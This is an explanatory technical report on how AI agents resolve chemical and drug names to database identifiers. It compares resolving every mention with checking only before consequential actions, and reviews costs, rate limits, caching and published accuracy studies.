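# Checking chemical and drug names in AI agent workflows: every mention, or only before consequential actions

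## Chemical names, identifiers and the two policies

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by using other software to read documents, query databases, fill in forms and sometimes place orders. Some agents now work with chemicals and medicines, and the same name in a prescription or laboratory protocol can refer to more than one substance. If an agent guesses the wrong one, the result may be only an error in a summary, or a patient may take the wrong tablets.

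The usual remedy is to look the name up in a reference database and use the database's identifier from then on. How often an agent should do this is less clear. It can check every name each time it appears, or only the names that a purchase, dispensing step, synthesis or dose depends on. Few studies compare these two policies directly, so much of the evidence comes from hospitals and from agents that do other work.

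A *mention* is one occurrence of a substance name in a prompt, a document, a tool's output or the agent's own text. A *canonical identifier* is a database code or structure string meant to denote exactly one substance or product. To *resolve* a mention is to map it to a canonical identifier using an outside database or a deterministic program rather than the model's memory. The *resolver* is the service or program that does the mapping.

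### Why a name can fail to denote one substance

Synonyms cause the least harm, though an agent that misses a synonym will still count one drug as two. Methanol and methyl alcohol, for example, are the same liquid, and both names lead to one structure. In *PubChem synonym filtering process using crowdsourcing*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2024), staff at the US government's open chemical database PubChem, distinguish this case from the troublesome one, in which a single name leads to several structures.

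Abbreviations are more ambiguous than full names. *Ambiguity of non-systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases* (Akhondi, Muresan and colleagues, 2015) lists AMP and AP among the recorded names of the antibiotic ampicillin. A biochemist would read AMP as adenosine monophosphate, a molecule found in every cell.

Brand names are also ambiguous about the substance. Lipitor usually means atorvastatin calcium, but people also use the name for atorvastatin alone, the part of the compound that lowers cholesterol. This is partly because the drug is a salt, and hydrates cause a similar problem when a name doesn't show whether water is included. Blue copper sulfate crystals hold five water molecules per unit of copper sulfate, while the white anhydrous powder holds none. Ten grams of the crystals contain only about 6.4 grams of copper sulfate, so the amount can be off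 by more than a third if a recipe lists only "copper sulfate".

*Look-alike names* are names of different substances that people easily confuse in writing or speech. For example, hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, can be mistaken for hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. Some drug lists use Tall Man lettering, which capitalises the distinguishing letters of such names, as in FLUoxetine. Language models confuse names too, at rates reported later with the errors of a tiered policy.

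Akhondi and colleagues examined eight chemical databases as they stood in February 2013 and counted a name as ambiguous if it led to more than one structure. The median share of ambiguous names was 2.5 percent within a single database (range 0.1 to 15.2) and 40.3 percent for names that two databases shared. An agent that consults two resolvers should therefore expect them to disagree fairly often. Ignoring stereochemistry, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space, reduced the ambiguity by a median of 13.7 percentage points. A good part of the disagreement thus concerns how each database draws what a pharmacist would call the same drug, so the 40.3 percent figure is not the chance of buying the wrong chemical.

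In June 2017, PubChem held 137.6 million distinct names, about 94 percent of which occurred only once. Kim and colleagues explain that most of those are catalogue numbers and similar codes, and others are long systematic names that a computer generated from a structure. The 94 percent figure is therefore little reassurance about the names people actually type, such as "glucose" or "lipitor". Many contributors reuse those names, which makes them the most open to disagreement.

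### What each kind of identifier denotes

An InChIKey stands for a chemical structure. *InChI, the IUPAC International Chemical Identifier* (Heller, McNaught and colleagues, 2015) describes how software produces it. The program takes a drawn or stored structure, numbers the atoms in a standard way, and writes a layered string called the InChI. The layers give the formula, the connections between atoms, and the positions of the hydrogens, followed by charge, stereochemistry and isotopes. The InChIKey is a short, fixed-length hash of this string. One block of its letters comes from the molecular skeleton and another from the finer features, so two mirror-image forms of a drug share the skeleton block but differ in the other.

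Anyone with the structure can compute the key for free. Two structures can in principle share a key, but the paper estimates the chance of a single clash in the skeleton block at 1.3 percent for a database of a billion compounds, so name confusion is a much bigger concern. The main limitation is that the key is computed from a structure. An agent that has only a name must first find the structure it refers to, and that step can be ambiguous.

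A PubChem CID also identifies a structure, but PubChem assigns it. Suppliers, laboratories and other databases deposit records, and PubChem standardises the structure in each one and gives the same CID to all records with the same structure. Many deposited records for aspirin therefore lead to one page. A tea extract can have a deposited record but no CID, because it has no single structure to standardise.

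A CAS number identifies a substance registered by CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society. CAS has registered over 290 million substances and numbers new ones in sequence, so the digits have no chemical meaning. Caffeine, for example, is 58-08-2. CAS scientists decide what counts as a substance, so the registry can include alloys, minerals, polymers, proteins and materials of unknown or variable composition. Structure codes represent many of these badly or not at all.

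The drawback is dependence on one authority, CAS. Anyone can search nearly 500,000 substances for free, but CAS charges for looking up the rest. Jacobs, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021*, warn that the CAS numbers on other free websites typically do not come from CAS and can be unreliable. CAS has an interest in this claim and employs several of these authors, but others work elsewhere. CAS also occasionally replaces a number when two registered substances turn out to be the same.

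An RxNorm code can denote a drug product that a pharmacy dispenses. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* gives the example of code 198013, "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet". RxNorm has separate codes for the ingredient (naproxen), a precise salt form, the ingredient with a strength, the ingredient with a dose form, and the branded product. Several codes can therefore be correct for the word "naproxen", but only some are specific enough to fill a prescription. RxNorm leaves out bulk powders and dietary supplements, so it is of little help to a chemist buying by the kilogram.

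The naproxen example also shows why the level matters. RxNorm includes "naproxen sodium 250 mg oral tablet" among the source names it groups under 198013, whereas an InChIKey would separate naproxen from its sodium salt. The two systems define "the same thing" differently, and neither is mistaken, so an agent that handles both laboratory and pharmacy tasks has to use the right definition for each.

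A code can also be a *valid but wrong identifier*, meaning that it exists and is well formed but denotes a substance other than the one intended. The last digit of a CAS number is a check digit. To calculate it, one multiplies the other digits, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds the products, and keeps the last digit of the sum. For caffeine, 8×1 + 0×2 + 8×3 + 5×4 = 52, so the check digit is 2. A typing error usually makes this check fail. But aspirin's number also passes, so if an agent attaches it to an order for caffeine, the check will not detect the mistake.

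### One resolution in four steps

Suppose a patient's record contains "Zocor 10 mg" and the resolver is RxNorm's public search service. Zocor is a brand of the cholesterol drug simvastatin.

The service first cleans the text by lower-casing the words, replacing punctuation with spaces, expanding the abbreviations it has on file and, according to the National Library of Medicine, removing salt forms. The library's *findRxcuiByString* page gives examples: "hctz" matches hydrochlorothiazide, and the search treats "morphine sulfate" as "morphine". This helps a pharmacy match untidy records, but it would mislead a chemist who has to weigh out the sulfate, and no later step restores the removed information.

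The next step is to look up the name. An exact search needs a stored name with the same wording, so it finds nothing for "Lipitor 10 mg Tab", but a search on the cleaned text finds a single code. For misspellings and odd abbreviations, the service offers an approximate search that ranks stored names by similarity to the query.

A person or program must then choose among the candidates. For "zocor 10 mg", the National Library of Medicine's documentation for *getApproximateMatch* shows two different codes at rank 1 with identical scores. One is named "simvastatin 10 MG [Zocor]", which gives a strength and a brand but no dose form. Even a single top-ranked candidate may be the wrong drug, because the ranking measures similarity of wording, and a misspelt name may resemble the wrong drug's name more than the right one's.

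PubChem makes part of this choice in advance, by a vote among its depositors. Kim and colleagues tested rules that assign a name to a structure if more than 60 or 70 percent of the votes agree on it. If no structure reaches the threshold, the votes are counted again with isotopes ignored, then with salts reduced to their main component, then with other distinctions dropped. A name that never reaches agreement gets no CID. A single answer from this kind of resolver may therefore reflect a majority vote, without showing that some depositors disagreed.

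The last step is to confirm with the user, if necessary. The rest of the record may resolve the ambiguity, for instance by showing that the patient has always had tablets. If it does not, and the difference matters, the agent asks. A *confirmation* is a question that the user must answer before the agent continues. A *silent lookup* is a resolution that the user does not see.

### The agent loop and the two policies

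A language model produces text and cannot search a database by itself. To use a resolver, it writes a structured request that names the tool and the text to look up. The surrounding program runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. This exchange is a *tool call*. The model uses the result to choose its next step, which may be another call, and continues until it judges the task complete. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for chemistry, describes the same cycle of interpreting a goal, calling tools, observing the results and revising the plan. Every extra lookup adds time to the cycle and usually adds text for the model to read.

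An agent following a *resolve-everything policy* resolves every mention when it appears. An agent following a *tiered policy* resolves a mention, or checks it more strictly, only when it judges the mention consequential. A mention is *consequential* if an error in it could change a purchase, dispensing step, synthesis or dose, or cause other harm. The strict check usually happens at a *gate*, the point just before an action where the agent must present a checked identifier.

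How often an agent interrupts people is a separate question from which policy it follows. An agent can resolve every mention without asking anyone a question. An agent that runs lightweight, silent lookups throughout and keeps the strict checks and confirmations for the gate still follows the tiered policy.

The best argument for resolving every name is that an agent reading a document cannot yet predict which ones will matter. A drug mentioned in passing on page two may be needed for an interaction check ten steps later, when the agent may be working from its own summary instead of the original wording. Li and colleagues stress that an agent must preserve chemical identity as it moves between representations and tools, because an error in a decision made in text can carry through to an invalid calculation or a physical experiment. Resolving every name also avoids the risk of misjudging which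 ones are important.

The argument for tiering is that an agent about to act knows what the identifier is for. A refill needs a product code with strength and dose form, and a synthesis needs a structure with the right salt. A passing mention seldom includes that information, so a lookup at that point may settle on the wrong level of detail, and the error then carries over into later steps. Making fewer checks can also allow each one to be stricter. The survey provides some support for tiering, since in the simplest agents, where a person or a fixed workflow completes each consequential transition, review or deterministic validation catches faulty structure strings before they reach the next tool.

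Neither passage in the survey measures the two policies. The second is also about strings that software cannot parse, which are much easier to catch than a well-formed code for the wrong drug.

### A pharmacy example

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to make the later comparisons concrete. An agent works for an outpatient pharmacy. In one session it reads a patient's record, answers the patient's questions, updates the allergy list, checks for drug interactions and drafts one refill, for naproxen 250 mg tablets. It encounters 60 mentions of 12 distinct substances. The record uses both "hctz" and "hydrochlorothiazide", lists hydroxyzine, and contains an old note reporting a rash after ampicillin.

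A resolve-everything policy, taken literally, requires 60 lookups. If the agent stores and reuses each result, the number falls towards 12, though a substance spelled two ways may need two lookups. The narrowest tiered policy requires one strict check, on the naproxen, just before the refill goes out.

That narrowest form may be too narrow. Nobody is ordering ampicillin today, but if the agent writes the wrong antibiotic into the allergy list, the mistake may surface months later, when another prescriber relies on the list. The interaction check can also miss a danger if any one of the patient's other drugs has the wrong code. Depending on what the pharmacy counts as consequential, the tiered agent must check one substance in this session, three or four, or all 12.

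## What lookups cost in time and money

The pharmacy agent could make 60 lookups in a session, or 12, or only one. Under ordinary assumptions, most of the delay and nearly all of the cost come from the language model, which has to stop, write a request and start again with the answer. The resolver costs little. An agent that arranges its calls well can therefore look up every substance for little more than the price of looking up one.

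### The parts of a lookup

A lookup is a tool call, so after the resolver searches its records, the model must run again to read the answer and continue. This extra run, called a *model turn*, can easily take longer than the search because the model processes its whole input again before it writes anything.

Lookups in PubChem and RxNorm are free, but companies that sell access to language models charge by the *token*, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. A lookup request might take 40 tokens and its answer 200. But if the patient's record and the conversation already fill 20,000 tokens, the model reads those again too, so the 240-token lookup adds more than 20,000 tokens to the bill. Many companies charge much less for text the model has just read, but they still charge for it.

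Some requests also fail and need another attempt. According to PubChem's *Programmatic Access* page, its servers return error 503 when they are down or too busy, and they cut off any request that runs longer than 30 seconds. The error may arrive as a formatted web page, which the agent's program should discard so that the operator doesn't pay for the model to read it. Servers at the National Library of Medicine return error 429, "Too many requests", to anyone who exceeds the library's limit. After either error, the program can pause and try again, and programs usually lengthen the pause after each failure. Repeating a search that found no match wastes time, because the search worked.

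### Total delay

Take *n* lookups. Let *h* be the time the model needs to process its input, *g* the time it takes to write one request, and *s* the time the request spends on the network and at the resolver, all in seconds. If the calls run one after another, they add a delay of

T = n × (h + g + s + e)

where *e* is the average time that retries add to one lookup. If a share *p* of attempts fails, a lookup fails p/(1 − p) times on average before it succeeds. If a failure takes *f* seconds to show and the program then pauses for *w* seconds, e = p/(1 − p) × (f + w).

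Retries add little time when failures show quickly. Suppose that 5 percent of attempts fail and the program pauses for one second after each failure. If the error arrives in 0.3 seconds, retries add about 4 seconds to 60 lookups. If each failed attempt hangs until PubChem's 30-second cut-off, they add about 98 seconds. If the program gives up on each attempt after 3 seconds, they add about 13 seconds.

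Many models can write several requests in one turn, and the program can then send them together. If the service accepts *r* requests a second, the last request starts (n − 1)/r seconds after the first, and the delay becomes

T = h + n × g + (n − 1)/r + s + E

where *E* is the time lost to the slowest run of retries, since retries for different names overlap. The model now processes its input once instead of *n* times, which is where most of the saving comes from. It still has to write every request, so *g* counts *n* times.

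Calls can run in parallel only if none depends on another's result. An agent can look up twelve drug names at the same time, but it can't look up a drug's available strengths until it has the drug's code.

### Limits at the public services

As of January 2025, PubChem asks that scripts send no more than 5 requests a second. It automatically slows down heavier users and directs people with large jobs to its bulk downloads. RxNav, the National Library of Medicine's set of tools for searching RxNorm, allows 20 requests a second per IP address, or 100 for users who supply a free key, according to the library's *Terms of Service*. The library plans to rename RxNav "RxNorm Tools" in February 2027.

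An agent that makes its calls one at a time will not reach either limit, because each model turn takes too long. The limits matter when many agents share one IP address, as they might in a hospital. If 50 sessions start together and each sends 12 names to RxNav, the 600 requests take about 30 seconds at the ordinary limit and 6 seconds with a key.

The terms for CAS Common Chemistry, the free part of the CAS registry, are less precise. In *CAS Common Chemistry API in R*, with examples tested in October 2025, Nguyen and Moen explain that users need a key, which CAS issues to people who fill in a form. In its terms for commercial users, CAS (2022) sets no numerical limit on requests but reserves the right to suspend access without notice for "excessive or unreasonable use". A company whose agent looks up every mention can't tell in advance how many lookups CAS would consider excessive.

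Some services allow a short burst of requests. Chemeo, a smaller chemistry database, allows 30 requests at once and then 2 a second, according to its *REST API* page. Sixty lookups would take about 15 seconds, instead of 30 at the steady rate alone. Chemeo's error message also includes the number of seconds to wait before trying again.

### Storing results

The simplest way to save time and money is to look up each distinct name once and reuse the answer. An agent that does this still follows a resolve-everything policy, because every mention gets an identifier, though most identifiers come from the agent's saved answers.

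The best available count of how often names repeat comes from chemistry. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) built ChemEAGLE, a group of cooperating agents that converts reaction schemes drawn in articles and patents into structured records. They tested it on 424 published graphics and audited the chemical names in the reference answers. After excluding 761 labels such as "3a", which refer to a drawing, they counted 1,724 mentions of only 190 distinct names. Looking up each name once instead of at every mention would cut lookups about ninefold (1,724 ÷ 190).

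That saving depends on one store serving all 424 graphics. Each graphic had only about four mentions, so an agent that emptied its store after each graphic would save much less. Chemistry is also a favourable case because solvents and common reagents recur across papers. In the invented pharmacy session the saving is fivefold, and a pharmacy that kept its store from one patient to the next would save more.

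The National Library of Medicine recommends storing lookup results for 12 to 24 hours, which limits the load on its servers while keeping the answers fairly current. CAS forbids commercial users to copy its content unless their contract allows it, and they must erase every copy when the licence ends, so a company should check its contract before it stores CAS numbers. If an agent resolves "AP" wrongly and stores the result, it will repeat the error at every later mention, so it is safer to store the meaning of an ambiguous abbreviation for one document only.

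Sharing results within a system also saves time. In ChemEAGLE, the image-reading tools run once per graphic, and every agent that needs their output reads the same stored copy. Each molecule therefore keeps one identifier throughout the run.

### Batching

A *batch* is a single request that carries many names or identifiers. *ChemInformant* (He, 2025) reports batch timings for the program of the same name, which fetches data from PubChem. The test started with 285 drug names, found PubChem CIDs for 280 of them, and fetched six properties for each of those 280 compounds. PubChemPy, a widely used older program, took 6.50 seconds for the job. ChemInformant took 1.40 seconds the first time and 0.135 seconds when it repeated the job from stored results.

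These figures come from the developer of the faster program, and they exclude the time spent resolving names to CIDs, the step that matters most here. PubChemPy's batch function accepts CIDs but not names, so He resolved the names beforehand. At 5 requests a second, sending 285 names one by one would take about 57 seconds, about 40 times as long as the 1.40-second fetch. Batching can make retrieval very fast once the identifiers are known, but it may do little to speed up name resolution.

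Batching can still help an agent when the resolver accepts only one name at a time. The model writes a list of names, and the surrounding program splits it into separate requests and sends them as fast as the rate limit allows. The resolver handles the same number of calls, but the model needs only one turn.

One invalid identifier can reportedly make a whole batch query to PubChem fail without a clear error message. An agent that reads untidy records will regularly encounter misspelt names, so the program should report success or failure for each item and retry only those that failed.

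### Local dictionaries and name-to-structure programs

Running the resolver on the agent's own computer removes the network delay and the rate limit. The National Library of Medicine offers RxNav-in-a-Box, a locally installed version of its lookup services, for users who need to exceed its rate limits.

An agent may not need a database to check systematic chemical names. OPSIN, an open-source program, works out a structure from the parts of a name. In "2-methylpropan-2-ol", for example, "propan" gives a chain of three carbon atoms, and the other parts identify the groups attached to the middle one. OPSIN can't work out a structure from "Lipitor", because a brand name doesn't describe one.

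For a reagent or solvent, ChemEAGLE first checks its own list of common abbreviations, then PubChem, then OPSIN. Its offline mode uses the list, stored results, a program that reads condensed formulas, and a local copy of OPSIN.

In the audit, Chen and colleagues switched off the abbreviation list and ran the 1,724 mentions through the remaining steps, along with rules that split up mixtures and hydrates. These steps resolved 1,509 mentions correctly (87.5 percent) and found no structure for another 182 (10.6 percent). Nearly all of the failures came from 40 shorthand names for reagents, mostly formulas of salts or organometallic compounds, such as KOtBu for potassium *tert*-butoxide. The abbreviation list covers all 40, so adding 40 entries to a local dictionary resolves most of the mentions that the other steps miss.

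The other 33 mentions, or 1.9 percent, led to a structure that disagreed with the reference answer. Chen and colleagues attributed all 33 to errors in the reference. However, they were judging their own system, and they compared only the skeleton block of the InChIKey, so two mirror-image forms of a drug would have counted as a match. The 87.5 percent is a reasonable guide to how many lookups need no further work, but a weaker guide to whether each answer is exact enough for an order.

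### The language-model fallback

When every other step fails, ChemEAGLE gets the structure from a single language model call and accepts it if RDKit, a chemistry program, can parse it. The structure comes from the model's memory, so this fallback doesn't strictly resolve the name. The RDKit test shows only that the structure is chemically possible.

Chen and colleagues tested this step on the 57 hardest names, made up of 46 that the rules could not resolve and 11 short abbreviations that web databases assign to more than one substance. They dropped 16 because the reference answer was faulty or the name had no possible answer. On the other 41, the seven models they tried were right 71 to 81 percent of the time, and 90 to 95 percent of the answers passed the RDKit test. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which they used for most of the work, got 75.6 percent right, and 92.7 percent of its answers passed. That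 works out to 31 correct answers, 7 valid but wrong identifiers, and 3 answers that RDKit rejected.

The fallback adds errors to an estimated 2.6 percent of mentions at most, since about 10.6 percent of mentions reach it and it gets 24.4 percent of those wrong. Counting only the answers that pass RDKit lowers the estimate to about 1.8 percent. Both figures assume that the model does equally well on common and rare names, so one frequent reagent that it always got wrong could push the rate higher. With the abbreviation list switched on, far fewer names reach the fallback.

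The extra call adds little time or expense by itself. Processing a whole graphic with ChemEAGLE and Gemini 3.7 Flash took about 90 seconds and cost about 11 cents, and resolving names was a small part of that work. The other paid models cost between 3 and 60 cents per graphic, a twentyfold range for the same task.

### Lookups in the background

An agent can also hide the delay from the user. While the model reads a patient's record, another program can pick out the drug names and send them to the resolver, so the identifiers are ready before the model needs them. The lookup takes no extra model turn.

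Finding the names is the weak point. ChemEAGLE includes MolNER, a small specialist model that marks chemical names in text. Chen and colleagues tested it on 3,000 abstracts using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed names and false finds. MolNER alone scored 87.6 percent. Having Gemini 3.7 Flash correct its output raised the score to 95.7 percent, but also brought back the cost of a large model. A cheap background process will miss some names, so an agent that relies on one should still check the names it uses in an order.

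### The pharmacy session, priced

All times, token counts and prices in this calculation are assumptions. The model takes 1.5 seconds to process its input and 0.5 seconds to write a request of 40 tokens. RxNav returns 200 tokens in 0.3 seconds, and no request fails. The record and conversation fill 20,000 tokens. The model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, with a 90 percent discount on text it has already read.

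Sixty calls in sequence take 60 × (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 138 seconds. The model rereads the 20,000 tokens sixty times, along with the answers accumulated so far, for a total of about 1.64 million tokens. By the parallel formula, twelve requests written in one turn take 1.5 + 12 × 0.5 + 11/20 + 0.3, or about 8.4 seconds. In the batch, the model writes one 80-token list in a second, and the program sends the twelve names to RxNav separately.

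| How the agent looks names up | Calls to RxNav | Extra model turns | Added delay | Added cost, no discount | Added cost, with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mention, in sequence | 60 | 60 | 138 s | $3.30 | $0.38 |
| Each substance once, in sequence | 12 | 12 | 28 s | $0.52 | $0.06 |
| Each substance once, in parallel | 12 | 1 | 8.4 s | $0.05 | $0.015 |
| Each substance once, as one batch | 12 | 1 | 3.4 s | $0.05 | $0.01 |
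| Naproxen only, at the order | 1 | 1 | 2.3 s | $0.04 | $0.005 |

Sixty calls in sequence would be hard to justify, because a user would wait more than two minutes, mostly for answers the agent already had. But the batch takes about a second longer than the single check on naproxen and costs at most a cent more. So saving time or money is a weak reason to leave the other eleven drugs unchecked, at least when their names are easy to resolve.

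Running the lookups in the background narrows the gap further. RxNav can answer all twelve in about 0.9 seconds, less time than the model takes to process its input, so they add no visible delay. The model still has to process the 2,400 tokens of answers, which costs about half a cent the first time. The single check can also become cheaper if the program that places the order looks up naproxen without a model turn.

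A faster or cheaper model would change these figures but probably not their order. The figures also leave out any accuracy the agent might lose through needless calls.

### Why ambiguous names cost the most

The table assumes that every name leads to one clear answer. Suppose two of the twelve do not, and the agent needs two more lookups for each, one to list the candidates and another to compare their details. The second lookup depends on the first, so they have to run in sequence. If the agent handles one name at a time, the two names add four model turns and 9.2 seconds to the 3.4-second batch. At 500 tokens per answer, they also add about 19 cents before any discount, compared with about 5 cents for the batch of all twelve. The two names then account for roughly three quarters of the total time and four fifths of the total cost.

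The names in the ChemEAGLE audit divide similarly. Rules alone found a structure for 144 of the 190 names, and the other 46 needed either a dictionary entry or a language model call. Most of those 46 were unrecognized rather than ambiguous, so adding each one to the dictionary resolves it permanently. An abbreviation with several accepted meanings may need checking each time it appears.

If the agent can't settle a name by itself, it has to ask someone, and that person's time soon costs more than the lookup. Chen and colleagues valued a chemist's time at $30 an hour. At that rate, a question that takes 20 seconds to answer costs about 17 cents, not counting the effect of the interruption on the user's attention.

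The ChemEAGLE study of human review shows the same imbalance on a larger scale, though the reviewers checked whole reactions rather than single names. Running ChemEAGLE cost 11 cents per graphic. When four chemists checked and corrected every reaction, the total rose to $5.36 per graphic, and 99.4 percent of the final records were correct. When they checked only the 35 percent of reactions that the system had scored as less certain, the total was $2.16 and accuracy was 96.6 percent.

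## Whether more lookups make an agent's answers more accurate

Needless lookups sometimes make an agent less accurate. This is a better reason to limit them than cost, since looking up all twelve drugs costs at most a cent more than looking up one. A lookup adds text to the model's input, and the model may act on that text even when it first read the name correctly. The closest evidence comes from experiments with chemistry agents, web search and calculators, which did not vary how many substance names an agent resolved.

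### Chemistry tools in 2024

Developers tested the first chemistry agents on very few tasks. ChemCrow, an early agent with 18 tools, was tested on 14. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, built a larger agent with 29 tools, including a PubChem search and converters between names and structures, and compared it with its underlying language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working without tools.

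Tools made the models much better at converting systematic names to structures. Without tools, GPT-4o wrote structures that software could parse for 66 percent of 50 names, but none were correct. With tools, it got 64 percent right. Claude's accuracy rose from 10 to 68 percent. Tools also raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting reaction products from 12 to 78 percent.

The tools mostly lowered accuracy on exam questions. GPT-4o's score fell from 80.5 to 71.0 percent on high school and college questions and from 40.5 to 33.8 percent on graduate-level ones. Claude's score fell by between 6 and 7 percentage points on each of those sets. On college-level calculations, Claude gained about 5 points and GPT-4o barely changed.

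A chemist and two doctoral students reviewed the GPT-4o version's mistakes. On the conversion, property and reaction tasks, over 99 percent of the 102 errors came from the tools, mainly from neural networks that predict reactions and properties. On the high school and college questions, over 90 percent of the 64 errors were reasoning errors partway through, such as choosing the wrong option after a correct analysis. Yu and colleagues suspect that using tools distracts the model from the question, or that confusing tool outputs mislead it, but they did not test either explanation.

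So lookups helped when the task depended on the information looked up, but giving the models tools the question didn't call for lowered accuracy. Both models are old, and the size of the losses may differ in current ones.

### Searching always, never or by choice

Newer models show a similar mix of gains and losses. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer the same questions three times: without a tool, with a forced tool call, and with the tool optional. Their *entity task* used 500 names of people, places, products and other things from real ChatGPT conversations. Each model wrote a paragraph about every name, and a second model split the paragraph into claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of claims that were correct.

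They also calculated a hindsight optimum, which takes the higher-scoring of the two answers to each item, with the tool or without it. No agent could follow this policy, since it would have to know both results in advance, but it shows the highest score that any method of choosing between them could reach.

The table gives the average scores of GPT-5.5, a commercial OpenAI model, and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The percentages are the share of items on which the model searched.

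| Task | Model | No search | Forced search | Model's choice | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Entities | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Real user questions | GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 (40%) |
| Real user questions | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 (38%) | 0.66 (36%) |
| Short factual questions | GPT-5.5 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
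| Short factual questions | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 (100%) | 0.79 (41%) |

On the entity task, GPT-5.5 did about as well whether it searched every time or never. Taking the better of the two results for each question gives the optimum score of 0.94, which suggests that search changed many individual answers, with gains and losses that nearly cancelled. Some of the gap between the optimum and the other two scores is probably due to chance. GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so picking the better of two runs would raise the score even if search did nothing.

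Forced search raised some of GPT-OSS-120B's scores and lowered others. Wu and colleagues sorted the scores into low, middle and high bands. Without search, 350 of the 500 entities fell in the low or middle band, and forced search moved 44 percent of those up. It moved down 32 percent of the 150 that started in the high band. Overall, 154 answers moved up, 56 moved down and 290 stayed in the same band.

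GPT-5.5 was less accurate on the short factual questions when it was forced to search. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the scores imply that forced search corrected about 11 percent of the answers and changed about 19 percent from right to wrong.

These results give only mixed support for selective lookups. On the entity task, all seven models scored at least as high when forced to search as when they chose whether to search. One of them, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, never chose to search and scored 0.70, compared with 0.83 when forced to search every time. Letting the model choose worked better in a few other cases, such as GPT-OSS-120B on real user questions. Selective lookups help only if the model chooses well when to search, and these models did not do so reliably.

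### How much of this applies to identifiers

The search tool returned up to five snippets, which could be about different things. Given the name "Sky Blue" and no search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and got full marks. With search, it received results about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, wrote mainly about the club, and scored 0.58. An agent could make the same mistake with "AMP" in a note about antibiotics if it correctly read the abbreviation as ampicillin, then looked it up and got adenosine monophosphate.

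A resolver is much less noisy than a web search because it usually returns a short record or a code, so error rates for search would be a poor estimate of those for identifier lookups. The calculator that Wu and colleagues also tested is a closer comparison, because it always gives the same exact answer to the same input.

Forcing models to use the calculator for plain multiplication raised accuracy from 0.90 to 1.00 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.99 to 1.00 for GPT-5.5. For squaring numbers of up to 40 digits, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 0.11 to 1.00. But on word problems with large numbers, where the model first has to work out what to calculate, the calculator lowered accuracy slightly for GPT-OSS-120B, from 0.66 to 0.64, and more for the Mistral model, from 0.52 to 0.28. GPT-5.5 improved a little. The calculator's arithmetic was presumably as good as before, so the errors probably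 came from what the models entered or how they used the result.

Looking up "ibuprofen" is like doing a plain multiplication. Looking up "copper sulfate" in a recipe is more like solving a word problem, because the agent has to work out from the recipe whether to look up the hydrate or the anhydrous salt. If it chooses the wrong one, the resolver will return a valid code for the wrong compound.

Looking up a name that the model already understands can't improve its reading of that name, but the code the lookup returns may be useful later for matching records or placing an order. If the surrounding program stores the code and keeps it out of the model's input until then, the lookup can't distract the model. Looking up every name this way should avoid most of the harm that Wu and colleagues measured, though they didn't test this arrangement.

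### Estimating when a call is needed

Since the models chose badly, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate, before any tool call, whether a model's unaided answer would fall short. Its input is the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a question.

Following the estimator worked moderately well on the entity task. It raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76, the same as searching every time, but needed searches on only 72 percent of items. With searches capped at 20 percent of items, the estimator changed the six open models' scores by between −0.02 and +0.03 compared with letting the models decide when to search.

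On real user questions, using the estimator to decide when to search lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.57 to 0.50. The estimator predicts whether the model will do badly alone, not whether searching will help. It sent 68 percent of the questions to search, which on average made this model's answers worse. Wu and colleagues trained another classifier to predict the benefit of searching, but its gains were small and inconsistent because the benefit also depends on what the tool returns. The same problem would arise with chemicals, because a company's internal code for an experimental drug may be unfamiliar to the model and also missing from PubChem.

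The method needs access to a model's internals, so the researchers applied it only to the open models. It chooses lookups by the model's uncertainty. Choosing them by the harm an error could do is a separate problem, because the model's uncertainty about "naproxen" may be the same in a summary and in a refill.

### When an identifier replaces the name

An agent that resolves every mention ends up with an identifier for each one. *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) gives a good reason not to pass only these identifiers to the next step, even though they are less ambiguous than names. The paper's benchmark, ChemIDBench, contains the same questions about each of 896 approved drugs, with the drug given by its common name, its systematic name or its SMILES string, a line of text that encodes its structure. Aspirin's SMILES string is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O.

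Seven open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters answered from memory when asked what condition a drug treats. Their accuracy fell from between 22.5 and 43.5 percent when they had the drug's name to under 4 percent when they had only its structure string. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, which has special training in chemistry, fell from 38.8 to 2.1 percent. The scoring was strict, so the size of the drop is more informative than the scores themselves.

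Answers to questions about structure were more accurate when the molecule was given as a string than as a name. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B correctly judged whether a molecule contains a benzene ring (a ring of six carbon atoms) for 76.7 percent of names and 94.6 percent of strings.

ChemDFM-v2.0-14B could correctly name 62 of the drugs from their structures. For those 62, its answers about what the drug treats were correct 3.2 percent of the time when it was given only the structure and 40.3 percent of the time when it was given the name, so failure to recognise the molecule doesn't explain the loss.

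Putting the name back beside the string recovered 92 to 99 percent of the lost accuracy across the six models tested this way. In a broader test, Saadi and Wang took the name from a database record and asked about four kinds of fact, including how the drug works. Adding the name recovered 84 to 99 percent of the lost accuracy. When the models had to supply the name from the structure themselves, they were right for at most 12 percent of molecules.

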